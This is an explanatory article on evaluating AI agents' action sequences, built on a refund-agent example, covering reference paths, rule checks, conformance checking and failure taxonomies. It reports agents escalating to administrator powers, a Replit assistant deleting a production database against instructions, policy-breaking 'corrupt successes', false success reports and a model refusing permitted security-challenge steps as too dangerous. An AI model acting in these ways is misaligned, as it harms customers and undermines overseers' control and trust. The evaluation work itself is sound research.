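# Trajectory evaluation of AI agents: defining reasonable action sequences and detecting excessive retries, redundant tool calls and privilege escalation

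## What is an agent trajectory, and why judge the path as well as the result?

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop, calling tools such as a database query or a payment function and reading the results until it stops. Its trajectory is the ordered record of its reasoning, tool calls and tool results on one task. Trajectory evaluation assesses the agent's sequence of actions, while outcome evaluation assesses only its final answer or the final state of the system.

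The distinction matters more as agents take over work that changes things, such as issuing refunds, making bookings and writing code. *TrajectoryDB* (Zheng and Yang, 2027) reports that agents' token use on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, grew about 14-fold from February to August 2026. By then, agents used nearly five times as many tokens (the word fragments providers use to measure and bill text) as human-driven use did.

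### The agent loop

A language model only turns text into more text, and a surrounding program makes it an agent by executing the tool calls it writes. The program sends the model a request containing the standing instructions, the user's message and everything that has happened so far. If the model's reply contains a tool call (a tool's name and arguments), the program executes the call, adds the result to the accumulated text and sends the next request. Zheng and Yang call one such request and the execution of the resulting tool call a step. The steps between a user's message and the agent's reply form a turn, and the turns form a session, which is one recorded run of the agent in testing or real use.

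In *Beyond the Final Answer*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) write a trajectory as $T = (s_1, s_2, \ldots, s_n)$. Every step before the last has four parts, $s_t = (th_t, a_t, i_t, o_t)$: a thought (the model's reasoning about what to do), an action (its choice of tool), an input (the arguments), and an observation (what the tool returns). The last step holds the final answer.

Each observation feeds into the next step, so mistakes carry forward. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026), in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, give the example of an agent that misreads an instruction in its first step and shows no sign of trouble until much later, when it is stuck repeating itself. Trajectories for repairing reported software faults often run past 40 steps, so a symptom can appear many steps after its cause.

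### A refund agent in three runs

Suppose an agent must refund one order. It has four tools. Two of them, find_order and check_policy, only read information. The tool issue_refund can pay money back on this order and no other, while admin_refund can pay money back on any account. Here are three recorded runs:

| Call | Run A | Run B | Run C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | find_order | find_order | find_order |
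| 2 | check_policy | find_order (same result) | check_policy |
| 3 | issue_refund (succeeds) | check_policy | issue_refund (times out) |
| 4 | | issue_refund (times out) | admin_refund (succeeds) |
| 5 | | issue_refund (succeeds) | |

All three runs end with one refund on record, so outcome evaluation cannot tell them apart.

The second issue_refund in run B is a retry, a repeat of a call after it failed or gave an unsatisfactory result. The second find_order is a redundant call, one the agent could have left out without making success less likely. If the agent had kept calling find_order and getting the same answer, it would have been in an unproductive loop, repeating a call without gaining new information or changing any state. Run C contains a privilege escalation, a move to broader permissions. Security engineers follow the principle of least privilege, under which a task should use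 the narrowest permissions that suffice. An escalation is a fault if the task did not need the broader permissions or if nobody authorised them.

### What a log records

To see any of this, a reviewer needs a log with enough in it. A full entry for the last call of run C might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Reasoning | The refund tool timed out, so try the other refund tool |
| Tool | admin_refund |
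| Arguments | Order number, amount |
| Observation | Refund recorded |
| Time | Start of the call, duration |
| Cost | Tokens read and written, price |
| Identity used | Administrator account |

Logs often include more than this, such as the model's name, the tools' versions, and counts of retries and timeouts, but they also often leave things out. OpenTelemetry, an open project that sets common formats for software logs, has fields for a tool call's identifier, arguments and result. But under its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, developers have to switch on the recording of message text, because it is likely to contain personal data. The conventions also advise against recording tool definitions by default, since these can be large. Without both, a reviewer of run C could not tell from the log why the agent turned to admin_refund or that this tool reaches every account.

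The standard is even weaker on identity. TinyFish's commentary, *the otel genai spec has an implicit reader*, points out that the standard's agent fields identify which software ran but not who authorised it to act or under what constraints. The verdict on run C depends on that missing information.

In long sessions, many agents replace their earlier messages with summaries to save space. Zheng and Yang note that an agent may then break a rule because the summary omitted it, and a reviewer can tell that this happened only from the original messages.

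### How to judge a result, and how to judge a path

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines the outcome as the final state of the environment, as opposed to what the agent says about it. An agent may report that it has booked a flight, but the test is whether the reservation exists in the database. For the refund agent, the test checks for exactly one refund, on the right order and for the right amount.

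Code, a human reader or a model judge (a language model that assesses a trajectory) can check the path. Anthropic gives the example of a refund, where the evaluation checks both the path and the result. Code confirms that the ticket is resolved and the refund processed. It also requires tool calls that verify the customer's identity, refund no more than 100 and send a confirmation, and it limits the conversation to ten turns. A model judge assesses whether the agent was sympathetic, explained the resolution clearly and based its answer on the policy it had retrieved.

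The two basic measures of any such detector are recall, the share of real faults that it flags, and precision, the share of its flags that are real faults. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, shows how misleading recall alone can be. The experiment used a scripted agent at a simulated support desk with a written refund procedure. It inserted single faults into correct runs, giving 100 clean runs and 300 faulty ones. In 175 of the faulty runs, the correct refund or escalation still happened, so a check of the final state would have passed them all. In one example, the agent issued a full-price refund without first checking eligibility.

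In 200 of the faulty runs, the final reply to the customer was identical to the one in the clean run. A model judge with 14 billion parameters, shown only the request and the reply, could not distinguish these runs from the clean ones. It flagged between 34% and 76% of the faults, depending on their type, but it flagged the clean runs just as often because the text was the same. When Mohammadi gave the same model every step and told it to check each one, it flagged all 200 faulty runs and none of the 100 clean runs.

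Precision depends on how common faults are. Over all 300 faults, including those that changed the reply, the step-checking judge had a recall of 86%. If 50 of every 1,000 real runs were faulty, it would catch about 43 of them. A hundred clean runs are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of 3.6%, and at that rate the judge would also flag about 34 sound runs, for a precision of 0.55. The judge that saw only the reply would have a precision of 0.09, or roughly ten false alarms for each real fault it caught. These figures come from one small simulated desk and one modest model, and they do not carry over to other settings. But whatever the model, a judge that sees only the reply cannot detect faults that never reach it.

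### Waste, brittleness and hidden harm

The plainest reason to look at the path is to find waste. Run B took five calls where three would do, and each call takes time and costs money. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, observe that common benchmarks score a success in 20 turns the same as a success in three, although the customer may have given up long before the end. Kim and colleagues measure waste by dividing the number of observations the answer needed by the number the agent collected. Run A scores 1, run C 3/4 and run B 3/5.

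Run B is also brittle, because the same behaviour might pay the customer twice on another day. After a timeout, the agent can't tell whether the refund went through unless it checks, and nothing in the trajectory suggests that it did. The run ended with a single refund either because the first call had not taken effect or because the payment system discarded the duplicate. Coding agents also succeed this way. *AgentLens* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) classed about one passing run in ten as lucky.

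Repeating a task and comparing the runs can reveal brittleness. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) scores the consistency of outcomes, paths and costs separately. To compare the order of actions in two runs, it counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into the other, then divides by the length of the longer sequence. If runs A, B and C were three attempts by the same agent, their outcome consistency would be 1. The distances between their paths are 0.4 for A and B, 0.25 for A and C, and 0.4 for B and C, so their path consistency, one minus the average distance, would be 0.65. This score reflects differences that the outcomes don't show, but it doesn't measure how serious those differences are. Run C, with its administrator's refund, counts as closer to run A than run B does, although run B is merely clumsy.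 Across 15 models, Rabanser and colleagues found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability.

Run C does a different kind of harm. The refund is correct, but the agent used a power over every customer's account to settle one order, and a mistake in the tool call's arguments could have sent money to a stranger. Mistakes in mathematical reasoning can often be fixed by going back a few lines, but *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) stresses that failures in tool use frequently have side effects that nobody can undo. For this reason, Rabanser and colleagues count constraint violations whether or not any harm is visible. They cite an incident in which an assistant from the software company Replit deleted a production database against explicit instructions.

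Cao and colleagues measured how often agents get the right result while behaving badly. They tested three models released in 2025 on a benchmark of simulated airline and retail customer service. They called a success corrupt if the agent reached the right end state but failed at least one of six checks, such as obeying the company's policy or reporting data truthfully. Between 27% and 78% of successes were corrupt, depending on the model and the domain. In retail, excluding corrupt successes cut Mistral-Large-3's success rate from 68% to 16% and put it behind Kimi-K2-Thinking, which it had beaten on the ordinary score.

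A model judge made these assessments, and a manual review of all 131 corrupt airline cases upheld about 94% of them. The range still overstates the number of bad action sequences, because many violations were in what the agent told the customer. In the airline cases, 24% to 35% of the violations were actions against policy. Similarly, *AgenTest* (Quan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that checking only the final state misses about 60% of the runs in which the agents it tested broke a business rule.

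Checking each call separately would also not be enough, because a series of actions can be unsafe even when every one of them looks acceptable on its own. Zheng and Yang report that OpenAI began to monitor whole trajectories of its long-running agents after observing this.

### Efficient, orderly or permitted

Judging an agent's path has a serious drawback when the test requires particular tool calls in a particular order. Anthropic reports that such tests are too rigid, because agents regularly find valid routes that the designers did not foresee, and advises that it is often better to grade what the agent produces. In its example, Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking test as written because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the passenger better. This objection applies much less to a limit on what the agent may do, such as a rule that admin_refund needs a person's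 approval. That rule would catch run C and leave the agent free to choose its own route otherwise.

A "reasonable" path can mean one that is efficient, with no call the agent could have left out; orderly, with all the required steps in the right sequence; or permitted, with every step inside the authority that someone gave the agent. Run A is reasonable in every sense, but a run can easily be reasonable in one sense and not another. An agent that skipped check_policy would finish in two calls, which is more efficient than run A but less orderly. An agent that called find_order again after a timeout, to see whether the refund had gone through, would make an extra call and be right to do so.

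Runs B and C rank differently depending on what is measured. Besides efficiency, Kim and colleagues score adaptivity. After a tool fails, an agent scores 1 if it acknowledges the failure and moves to a sensible alternative, and 0 if it keeps trying the same tool. Run C switched tools and would probably score 1, while run B repeated the failed call and would probably score 0. Run C also scores higher on efficiency, 0.75 to 0.6. It therefore ranks higher on two sensible measures even though it turned to administrator powers, and it falls below run B only when the evaluation checks permission. Cao and colleagues' results show a similar split. Mistral-Large-3 scored 0.86 in retail tasks and 0.89 in airline tasks for avoiding needless calls, yet it complied with policy in only 50% of retail runs and 36% of airline runs.

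Huo and colleagues list a formal account of what makes a trajectory acceptable among the field's open problems. *AgentTrustCI* (Gupta, 2026) describes an agent that must fetch the details of a product whose number it already has, but searches the catalogue first, then fetches the product and answers correctly. The paper leaves it to the owner of the workflow to decide whether the extra search is acceptable. The second find_order in run B needs the same decision. An extra lookup hardly matters where lookups are free, but where each one opens a customer's personal file, the owner may well want to count it as a fault.

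## How can a reasonable path be written down in advance?

The simplest way to define a reasonable path is to store one as a reference trajectory. A developer either picks a run that went well or writes out the calls an expert would make. A program can then compare every later run with the reference using little compute, and the same run will always get the same result. For the refund agent, the obvious reference is run A, which calls find_order, check_policy and issue_refund in that order.

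### Matching a run against a reference

Google Cloud's *Evaluate Gen AI agents* describes several standards for how closely a run must match the reference. Exact match requires the same calls in the same order and nothing else. In-order match requires every reference call in the reference's order, but lets the agent make other calls in between. Any-order match also allows other calls, and requires every reference call but in any order. LangChain's *How to evaluate your agent with trajectory evaluations*, a guide to an open-source toolkit, adds a subset mode, in which the agent may make only calls that appear in the reference, and a superset mode, in which it must make at least those calls.

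Superset mode is the same as any-order match. LangChain's "unordered" mode sounds like any-order match too, but it permits no extra calls. A team that moves its tests from one toolkit to the other could therefore get different verdicts without noticing.

| Test | Run A | Run B | Run C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| In-order | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Any-order or superset | Pass | Pass | Pass |
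| Subset | Pass | Depends on how repeats count | Fail |

Run B's extra calls repeat calls in the reference. The run passes the subset test if the program only checks whether each call appears in the reference, and fails if each reference call can match only one call in the run.

*Evaluation Criteria*, in the documentation for Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK), lists exact match as the default. It recommends strict matching for regression tests (checks that an update has not changed established behaviour), fixed workflows and tasks where a small deviation can change the outcome a lot. Exact match is too strict for the refund agent. It fails both run B and run C, and it would also fail an agent that sensibly checked the order after a timeout. In-order match is too lenient, since it passes the run that used administrator powers.

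Subset mode fails run C because admin_refund isn't in the reference. But it would also fail an agent for using a harmless read-only tool that the reference's author hadn't thought of.

### Partial credit

Scores between 0 and 1 show how far a run departs from the reference. Precision and recall here describe calls, where earlier they described detected faults. Precision is the share of the run's calls that match a call in the reference, and recall is the share of the reference's calls that the run made. If the run has $|P|$ calls, the reference has $|R|$, and the program can form $|M|$ matching pairs, then

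$$\text{precision} = \frac{|M|}{|P|}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|M|}{|R|}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

F1 is high only when precision and recall are both high. The length ratio, $|R|/|P|$, compares only the number of calls, not what they were.

| Run | Precision | Recall | F1 | Length ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
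| B | 3/5 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.6 |
| C | 3/4 | 1 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Skips check_policy | 1 | 2/3 | 0.8 | 1.5 |

Run C, even with its administrator's refund, scores higher than run B on every measure that separates them. An agent that never looks at the refund policy also beats run B on F1. A length ratio above 1 means only that a run was shorter than the reference. That agent's ratio is 1.5 because it skipped the policy lookup, the call that mattered here, so the ratio is not evidence of exceptional efficiency.

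The ranking of B and C also depends on how calls are counted. The scores in the table match calls one to one, as does *AuditKIT* (2026), a toolkit for evaluating models and agents. Google Cloud instead counts a call as correct if it appears anywhere in the reference, so run B's repeats all count and its precision rises from 3/5 to 1. In the Python toolkit documented in Pydantic's *Agentic Evaluators*, the in-order score uses the longest common subsequence, which is the longest list of calls that occurs in both sequences in the same order, with gaps allowed. By default, the toolkit first drops every call that ended in an error.

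| Counting convention | F1, run B | F1, run C |
|---|---|---|
| Each reference call pairs with one call | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| Repeats count as matches | 1 | 0.86 |
| Failed calls dropped, then in-order | 0.86 | 0.67 |

The last row assumes that the log records the timeouts as errors. Its order of the runs seems right, but only because run C's one issue_refund call is dropped. If that call had succeeded and the agent had then also called admin_refund, the customer would have been paid twice and run C would score 0.86 again. Dropping failed calls also makes an agent that failed ten times before succeeding look identical to run A. Pydantic's separate limit on the number of tool calls counts failures by default, because they still use time and tokens.

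### Tool names and arguments

So far the comparison has used only the tools' names, which can be dangerous. In Google Cloud's sample data, the reference switches off one device in a house and the agent switches off another, but the tool names match perfectly.

Requiring identical arguments creates the opposite problem. LangChain's *AgentEvals* package does this by default, so a weather lookup for "SF" fails if the reference has "San Francisco". Developers can instead set it to ignore arguments, accept calls with extra or missing arguments, or use their own comparison for a particular tool. For issue_refund, a sensible comparison would require the right order number and amount and ignore the wording of any free-text reason. *Agent WARPP* (2025), a system for keeping agents to set workflows, computes precision and recall on tool names and separately reports the share of argument values that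 the agent filled in correctly. This helps a developer tell whether the agent chose the wrong tool or used the right one incorrectly.

When comparisons are looser, one call may match several calls in the reference. Suppose the reference contains a lookup of any order and a lookup of order 7, and the agent looks up order 7 and then order 8. A program that takes the first match pairs order 7 with "any order", which leaves no match for order 8. *AuditKIT* avoids this by searching for the largest possible set of pairs (a maximum bipartite matching), which here includes both calls.

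The result also depends on which call the program inspects. Pydantic's argument check inspects only the first successful call to a tool unless the developer chooses otherwise. If an agent issued two refunds for different amounts, the default check would not inspect the second amount.

*AuditKIT* points out that a list of calls does not show whether the agent used their results. An agent could call check_policy, read that the order isn't eligible, and issue the refund anyway, yet still match the expected names and arguments perfectly, with precision, recall and F1 all equal to 1.

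### Rules in place of whole paths

The rule suggested earlier, that admin_refund needs a person's approval, corrects the verdict on run C if it acts as a gate, so that any run that breaks it fails. Anthropic describes evaluations that combine several checks by weighting them, requiring all of them to pass, or mixing the two methods. With ten equally weighted checks, an agent that misused admin_refund but passed the other nine would score 90%. With the rule as a gate, run C fails, and the F1 scores are needed only to compare runs A and B.

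Once a rule like this is in place, much of the reference path becomes unnecessary. The developer can write down what must happen, what must not happen, what must come first and which arguments are acceptable, and leave the agent free in everything else. A short list for the refund agent might look like this:

| Kind of rule | Rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Required action | Call check_policy | Pass | Pass | Pass |
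| Forbidden action | No admin_refund without approval | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Ordered actions | check_policy before any payment | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Ordered actions | After a payment times out, find_order before paying again | Not triggered | Fail | Fail |
| Condition on arguments | Refund no more than the order's price | Pass | Pass | Pass |

The rule about timeouts shows that run C risked a double payment just as run B did, since neither agent checked before its next attempt. The matching scores did not detect this. Rules can also refer to what a tool returned. For example, the rule "Call issue_refund only if check_policy returned 'eligible'" closes the gap that *AuditKIT* describes. Where developers have labelled their tools by privilege, one rule can cover a whole class of tools.

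Plain code can check every rule in the table. ADK also accepts rules written as English sentences, for example that the agent must find a place's coordinates before asking for its weather. A model judge answers yes or no several times on whether the agent met the rule, and the majority answer is used. This seems wasteful for checking the order of two named tools, which a few lines of code can do reliably, but it makes sense for conditions that code can't check, such as whether the customer understood what they were agreeing to. Strands Agents' *Trajectory Evaluator* combines the two approaches by giving a model judge the exact, in-order and any-order tests as tools, which it can use while applying a written scoring guide.

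### Finding the rules

Most agents don't come with a list of rules. Quan and colleagues give the example of Alice, who asks an airline's agent to add a bag to Bob's reservation. The agent adds the bag, charges Bob's credit card and reports success. The agent's instructions require it to identify the user, and the tool accepts a reservation number, but no written rule requires the reservation to belong to the person asking.

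Their system, AgenTest, uses a language model to collect rules from several sources. Tool definitions yield limits on arguments and some rules about order. If a tool needs a value that only another tool can supply, the agent must call the other tool first. The agent's standing instructions yield more rules, each with a supporting quotation, and AgenTest then rechecks every unquoted passage for rules it missed. Last, the model proposes rules from its general knowledge of the business, such as the one that would have protected Bob. AgenTest discards a proposal if it depends on something that the agent's instructions, tools and data never define, because no run could be shown to break it.

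For three customer-service agents (airline, retail and telecom), this process produced 483 candidate rules. AgenTest merged duplicates, filled gaps and filtered the rest, leaving 369 rules, which it then split into 551 specific situations. Each is written in the Given-When-Then format used in software testing. *Given* describes the circumstances, *When* the request, and *Then* what the agent must, may or must not do. A specification for the refund agent might read "Given an order that the policy excludes from refunds, when the customer asks for one, then the agent must not call issue_refund or admin_refund."

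The airline allows a cancellation if the customer booked within the past 24 hours, if the airline itself cancelled the flight, if the ticket is in business class, or if the customer's insurance covers the reason. Each condition gives a separate situation in which the agent may cancel. Testing the prohibition requires a situation in which all four conditions fail, because any one of them would permit the cancellation. AgenTest derives two such situations, one in which the customer has no insurance and one in which the insurance doesn't cover the reason.

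To run a test, AgenTest sets up the database to match the *Given* part and has a language model play the customer. Code checks tool calls, arguments and database changes. A model judge checks conversational conditions and must support each decision by quoting the trajectory. Without a quotation from the trajectory, the condition is left undecided. In the simplest test cases, code did 85% of the checks.

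Quan and colleagues tested each of the three agents with two underlying models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen-3.8-Flash. AgenTest found 89 bugs with DeepSeek and 121 with Qwen. Three other methods together found 26 with DeepSeek and 49 with Qwen. These methods were two automatic test generators and the hand-written tasks of τ²-bench, the benchmark that supplied the agents. Each specification that an agent broke counted as one bug, however often the agent broke it, and two of the researchers read the runs to confirm each bug.

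Some of this advantage arises because bugs are counted by AgenTest's own specifications and AgenTest made more runs than some of its rivals. But even in 278 runs, the size of the hand-written task set, it found about 20 bugs on DeepSeek, compared with the task set's five. The other methods found 20 bugs on DeepSeek and 25 on Qwen that AgenTest missed. Most of these arose in long conversations that chained several goals together, whereas AgenTest tests one specification at a time.

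With written rules and a simulated customer who simply made the request, AgenTest found only six bugs on DeepSeek. It found the rest by making the rules harder to follow, for example by having the customer miss a condition by a narrow margin or give consent before the agent had listed the details. So if recorded sessions contain no violations of a rule, the agent may be reliable, or the situations in which it is likely to break the rule may never have come up.

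The researchers found two reasons why checks of the final state miss about 60% of the buggy runs. In 42% of the buggy runs on DeepSeek and 37% on Qwen, the database had not changed, so there was nothing to detect. In the other missed runs, the agent left the database in a state that a proper run could also have produced. A bag on Bob's reservation looks the same whether Bob or Alice asked for it, just as run C's refund looks the same whichever tool paid it.

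Automatically mined specifications are good enough to be useful, but they still need human review. Reviewers judged 88% of the 551 specifications correct. The share was 100% for those drawn from tool definitions, 91% for those from the agents' instructions and 81% for those from the model's general knowledge. Some of the incorrect ones would have penalised good behaviour. For example, one prohibited duplicate items in an exchange, although the exchange tool explicitly allowed them. The checker that applied the specifications also made mistakes. Its precision was 83%, so about one in six of its alarms was false. The best judge among the other methods had a precision of 47%.

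Agents may also break a written rule often. The instructions for all three agents forbid sending a message and calling a tool in the same turn. In the simplest tests, the agents broke this rule in 69% of cases with DeepSeek and 32% with Qwen. Quan and colleagues left it out of their counts because it would have added the same violation to every method's total. A company that turned its own instructions into tests would probably find a similar rule and have to decide whether breaking it mattered.

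Of the 89 bugs on DeepSeek, however, 45 broke rules that neither the instructions nor the tools stated, as did 44 of the 121 on Qwen. It seems unfair to blame a model for breaking a rule it never received. Quan and colleagues treat these bugs as defects of the whole system, to be repaired in the instructions or the tools, which is sensible if the aim is to prevent errors such as charging one customer for another's luggage.

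### Conformance checking

Unlike separate rules, a process model gives an overall picture of which paths are allowed. It is a diagram of the activities in a piece of work, with branches where there is a choice and loops where steps may repeat. Researchers in process mining, the study of records from organisations' computer systems, have long compared such diagrams with what people did. They call this conformance checking, and the same methods work on an agent's tool calls.

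*A Task Taxonomy for Conformance Checking* (2025) describes one common method, token replay, which works a little like moving a counter around a board. A token starts at the beginning of the diagram. Each activity consumes the token in front of it and produces one behind it for the next activity. If the record contains an activity whose token isn't there, the program supplies one and counts it as missing. Any tokens left on the board at the end count as remaining. *Process Mining of Patient Flow in an Emergency Department* (2026), which applied the method to hospital records, gives the usual formula for fitness, where $p$, $c$, $m$ and $r$ are the numbers of produced, consumed, missing and remaining tokens:

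$$f = 1 - \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{m}{c} + \frac{r}{p}\right).$$

Take a model with find_order, check_policy and issue_refund in a row, and an agent that skips check_policy. The running totals are:

| Event | Produced | Consumed | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| find_order | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| issue_refund | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| End | 3 | 3 | 1 |

The call to issue_refund needs the token that check_policy would have produced, so the program adds the missing token. The token that find_order left for check_policy is never consumed, so $r = 1$. Fitness is therefore 1 − ½(1/3 + 1/3), or 0.67, compared with 1 for run A.

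Run B also scores 0.67. Its second find_order and second issue_refund each need a token that isn't there, which gives $p = c = 6$ and $m = r = 2$. The score alone can't distinguish an agent that ignored the refund policy from one that repeated itself. The position of the missing token is more useful because it separates these cases and shows a developer which step the agent left out. Replay also patches each problem as it arises, which can make a run look worse than it is. Alignment methods avoid this by searching for the allowed path closest to the run, which takes more computation.

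A developer who thinks repeated lookups are harmless can draw a loop around find_order, and that part of run B will then fit. But every loop and branch makes the model more permissive, and an agent could never deviate from a model that permits any call at any time. The emergency-department study warns that a model can reach perfect fitness just by allowing too much, so it also measures how much behaviour the model permits that the records don't contain.

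The diagram doesn't include admin_refund, which run C called. Software that skips activities it doesn't recognise would give run C a fitness of 1, so a rule against the tool is still necessary.

### The case for grading only the outcome

A more basic objection is that if several paths lead to a good result, writing down only one penalises agents for finding the others. Anthropic's advice to grade what the agent produced, mentioned earlier, rests on this argument, and Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* also advises against enforcing a rigid sequence of tools in complex tasks. According to *DynSTEER* (2026), most existing trajectory evaluators still rely on a single reference path. That could go badly wrong outside a tidy example, since the hospital records contained 884 different routes through one emergency department.

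Writing down more than one path partly answers the objection. *AuditKIT* accepts a list of valid routes and scores a run against the one that fits it best, and Sahoo and colleagues merge several successful runs into a tree of acceptable ones. *AuditKIT* describes its best-route score as optimistic, because the program picks the route based on what the agent did. Someone must also think of the routes or have examples of them, and an agent may still find a new one.

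Outcome grading can also be too rigid. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing scientific results, partly because the grader rejected 96.12 where it expected 96.124991. After researchers fixed this and other faults in the test and ran the model in a less restrictive program, the score rose to 95%. Anthropic's example of the flight-booking loophole is also weaker evidence against path checks than it first appears. The task came from τ²-bench, which grades runs mainly by the final state of the database, so the agent's solution largely departed from the outcome the test's designers had expected, rather than from a prescribed path.

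A specification can set strict constraints without fixing the path, as with the ban on unapproved use of admin_refund. Anthropic's refund example requires certain calls and caps the amount but doesn't prescribe an order. Google advises against rigid sequences but also recommends having a model judge consider whether the chosen steps solved the problem safely, which can't be determined from the outcome alone.

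The evidence on corrupt successes supports this reply. Cao and colleagues argue that a deployed system must reject a task completed by bypassing authorisation or inventing a confirmation, even if the end state looks good. Outcome checks alone miss such corrupt successes, but they are still needed to catch failures that path checks can miss. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) studies one such failure, in which agents report success when the task has failed, and notes that the two kinds of case don't overlap.

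How to combine the checks is a real choice. *EnvFactory* (2026), a method for training tool-using agents, starts from the observation that neither a reference path nor the final database can settle whether a run was valid. Independent lookups may come in any order, for example, and a limit on the number of search results may vary harmlessly. The method therefore rewards the agent with

$$R = \alpha R_{\text{traj}} + (1-\alpha) R_{\text{state}} - \gamma P_{\text{length}},$$

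where $R_{\text{traj}}$ measures agreement with a reference path, $R_{\text{state}}$ measures agreement with the expected database, $P_{\text{length}}$ penalises long sequences, and $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ set the weights. This is reasonable for harmless variation, but it lets a good result make up for a bad action. If F1 served as the path score, with $\alpha$ at one half and no length penalty, run C would earn 0.93 and run B 0.88. A training process that used this reward would favour the agent that reached for administrator powers, unless a strict rule set the reward for such runs to zero.

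Strict rules have drawbacks, and it is easy to write too many. One test for a rule is whether breaking it would be unacceptable even if everything turned out well. A ban on unapproved use of admin_refund clearly passes this test. A rule that find_order must come before check_policy does not, since both calls only read information and either could come first. "Call check_policy before any payment" is less clear. It seems essential when the agent has to look up the refund policy, but if a developer puts the policy into the agent's standing instructions, agents will fail the rule for not looking up information they already have.

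Huo and colleagues find that developers seldom turn such rules into tests. Developers read trajectories in monitoring tools when looking for a fault, but rarely save what they looked for as an automatic check. Many of these checks are simple enough to run before a tool acts as well as afterwards. Quan and colleagues suggest also running their coded checks on ownership, arguments and the order of calls beforehand, so that the software would block an attempt to put Alice's bag on Bob's reservation.

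## How do expert reviewers decide whether a path was reasonable?

Rules and reference paths cover only what their authors anticipated. When an agent does something else, someone who knows the work has to read the trajectory and judge it. One reader's impression is weak evidence, because another may judge the same run differently. Careful reviewers therefore turn their judgements into a rubric (written instructions for labelling) and check whether several people applying it independently reach the same verdicts.

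### Choosing sessions and reading them

Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, divide log analysis into seven steps: defining the purpose, organising the logs, exploring them, narrowing the question to signs a reader could look for, building an automatic detector, validating it against human labels, and using the results. They warn that people are often tempted to rush or skip the exploration step, which includes reading transcripts by hand.

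Reviewers can't read every run, so they read a sample. Dubois and colleagues suggest mixing random picks with deliberate ones, such as runs of different lengths, runs that hit an error or a limit, successes with suspiciously few steps, and tasks where repeated attempts ended differently. For the refund agent, that would mean some ordinary runs, some with timeouts, and as many as possible that called admin_refund. Such a sample is good for discovering kinds of fault but exaggerates how common they are. One published recommendation is to begin with at least 100 traces, but *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that this number isn't based on any measurement.

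Reviewers first read trajectories without preset categories. This method comes from grounded theory, which social scientists have used for about 60 years to build categories from data. *Using Grounded Theory for Agent Behavior Analysis at Scale* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes its three stages. In open coding, the reader attaches a short label to each notable incident. In axial coding, the reader groups the labels, for example by cause or consequence. In theoretical coding, the reader connects the groups into an explanation.

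Open coding of the refund runs might produce the labels "looked up the same order again", "paid again without checking" and "switched to the administrator tool after a timeout". The last two belong together because both break the rule about checking the order after a timeout. A reviewer who started with separate categories for retries and permissions would probably have missed the connection. Reviewers stop reading at saturation, when new sessions no longer add categories.

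Reviewers need to read the traces themselves, because a list of failures borrowed from elsewhere can omit important ones. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* reports that an early taxonomy for one project left out the failures that dominated its traces, although public taxonomies covered related ones. Simple keyword searches can also miss failures. Dubois and colleagues read a model's traces to learn why it had done unexpectedly badly on computer-security challenges, and found that it was declining key steps as too dangerous. A search for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" caught only a few of these refusals, because models worded them in so many ways.

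### MAST and later taxonomies

The best-known taxonomy built this way is MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (2025). Six expert annotators studied 200 traces, averaging more than 15,000 lines each, from seven open-source multi-agent systems. They identified 14 failure modes in three groups: faults in the system's design, in coordination between agents, and in checking the result. Three of the annotators independently labelled 15 traces and reached a Cohen's kappa (a measure of agreement corrected for chance) of 0.88.

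The most common failure mode was step repetition, in which agents redo work they have already completed. It made up about one in six of the failures recorded in the systems studied, which is not the chance that a run contains a needless repeat.

MAST is a good starting list but leaves a lot out. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) collected failures from research papers and from GitHub, a site where developers share code and report faults, and sorted them into 65 types. In a random sample of 50 failures, the researchers judged that 39 could not be described using MAST. The two lists differ partly in subject, since the GitHub reports include problems with building and maintaining the software around an agent. MAST makes finer distinctions about coordination between agents than the 65-type list does.

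In *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (2026), Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues, several of whom had worked on MAST, used language models to draw up a new taxonomy of failures for each system from its own traces. Their method, AdaMAST, fixes only three broad headings: failures of the overall system, of a particular role within it, and of knowledge about the subject. Across six subject areas, two taxonomies shared on average 14% of the categories found in either. The overlap rose to 50% when the researchers compared only broad families of failure. So different agents fail in broadly similar ways, but the specific faults a reviewer needs to recognise mostly differ from one agent to another.

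Cemri and colleagues compared these categories with human judgement using *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025), a set of 148 traces in which four annotators with software expertise had marked 841 errors. On the question-answering traces, a panel of models matched the experts' labels better with AdaMAST's categories (kappa 0.68) than with TRAIL's hand-written ones (0.52). The practical advantage was sometimes tiny, though. A coding agent solved 35 of 50 tasks when it checked its work against AdaMAST's categories and 34 when it used MAST's fixed list.

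Reviewers also need to describe ordinary behaviour, which a taxonomy of faults doesn't name. In *How to Interpret Agent Behavior*, Gao, Sun and colleagues (2026) offer a neutral vocabulary of 10 actions, such as planning, retrieval and evaluating, divided into 46 sub-actions and 120 finer categories. They built it from 565 descriptions of agents in research papers, so it may miss behaviour that researchers seldom write about.

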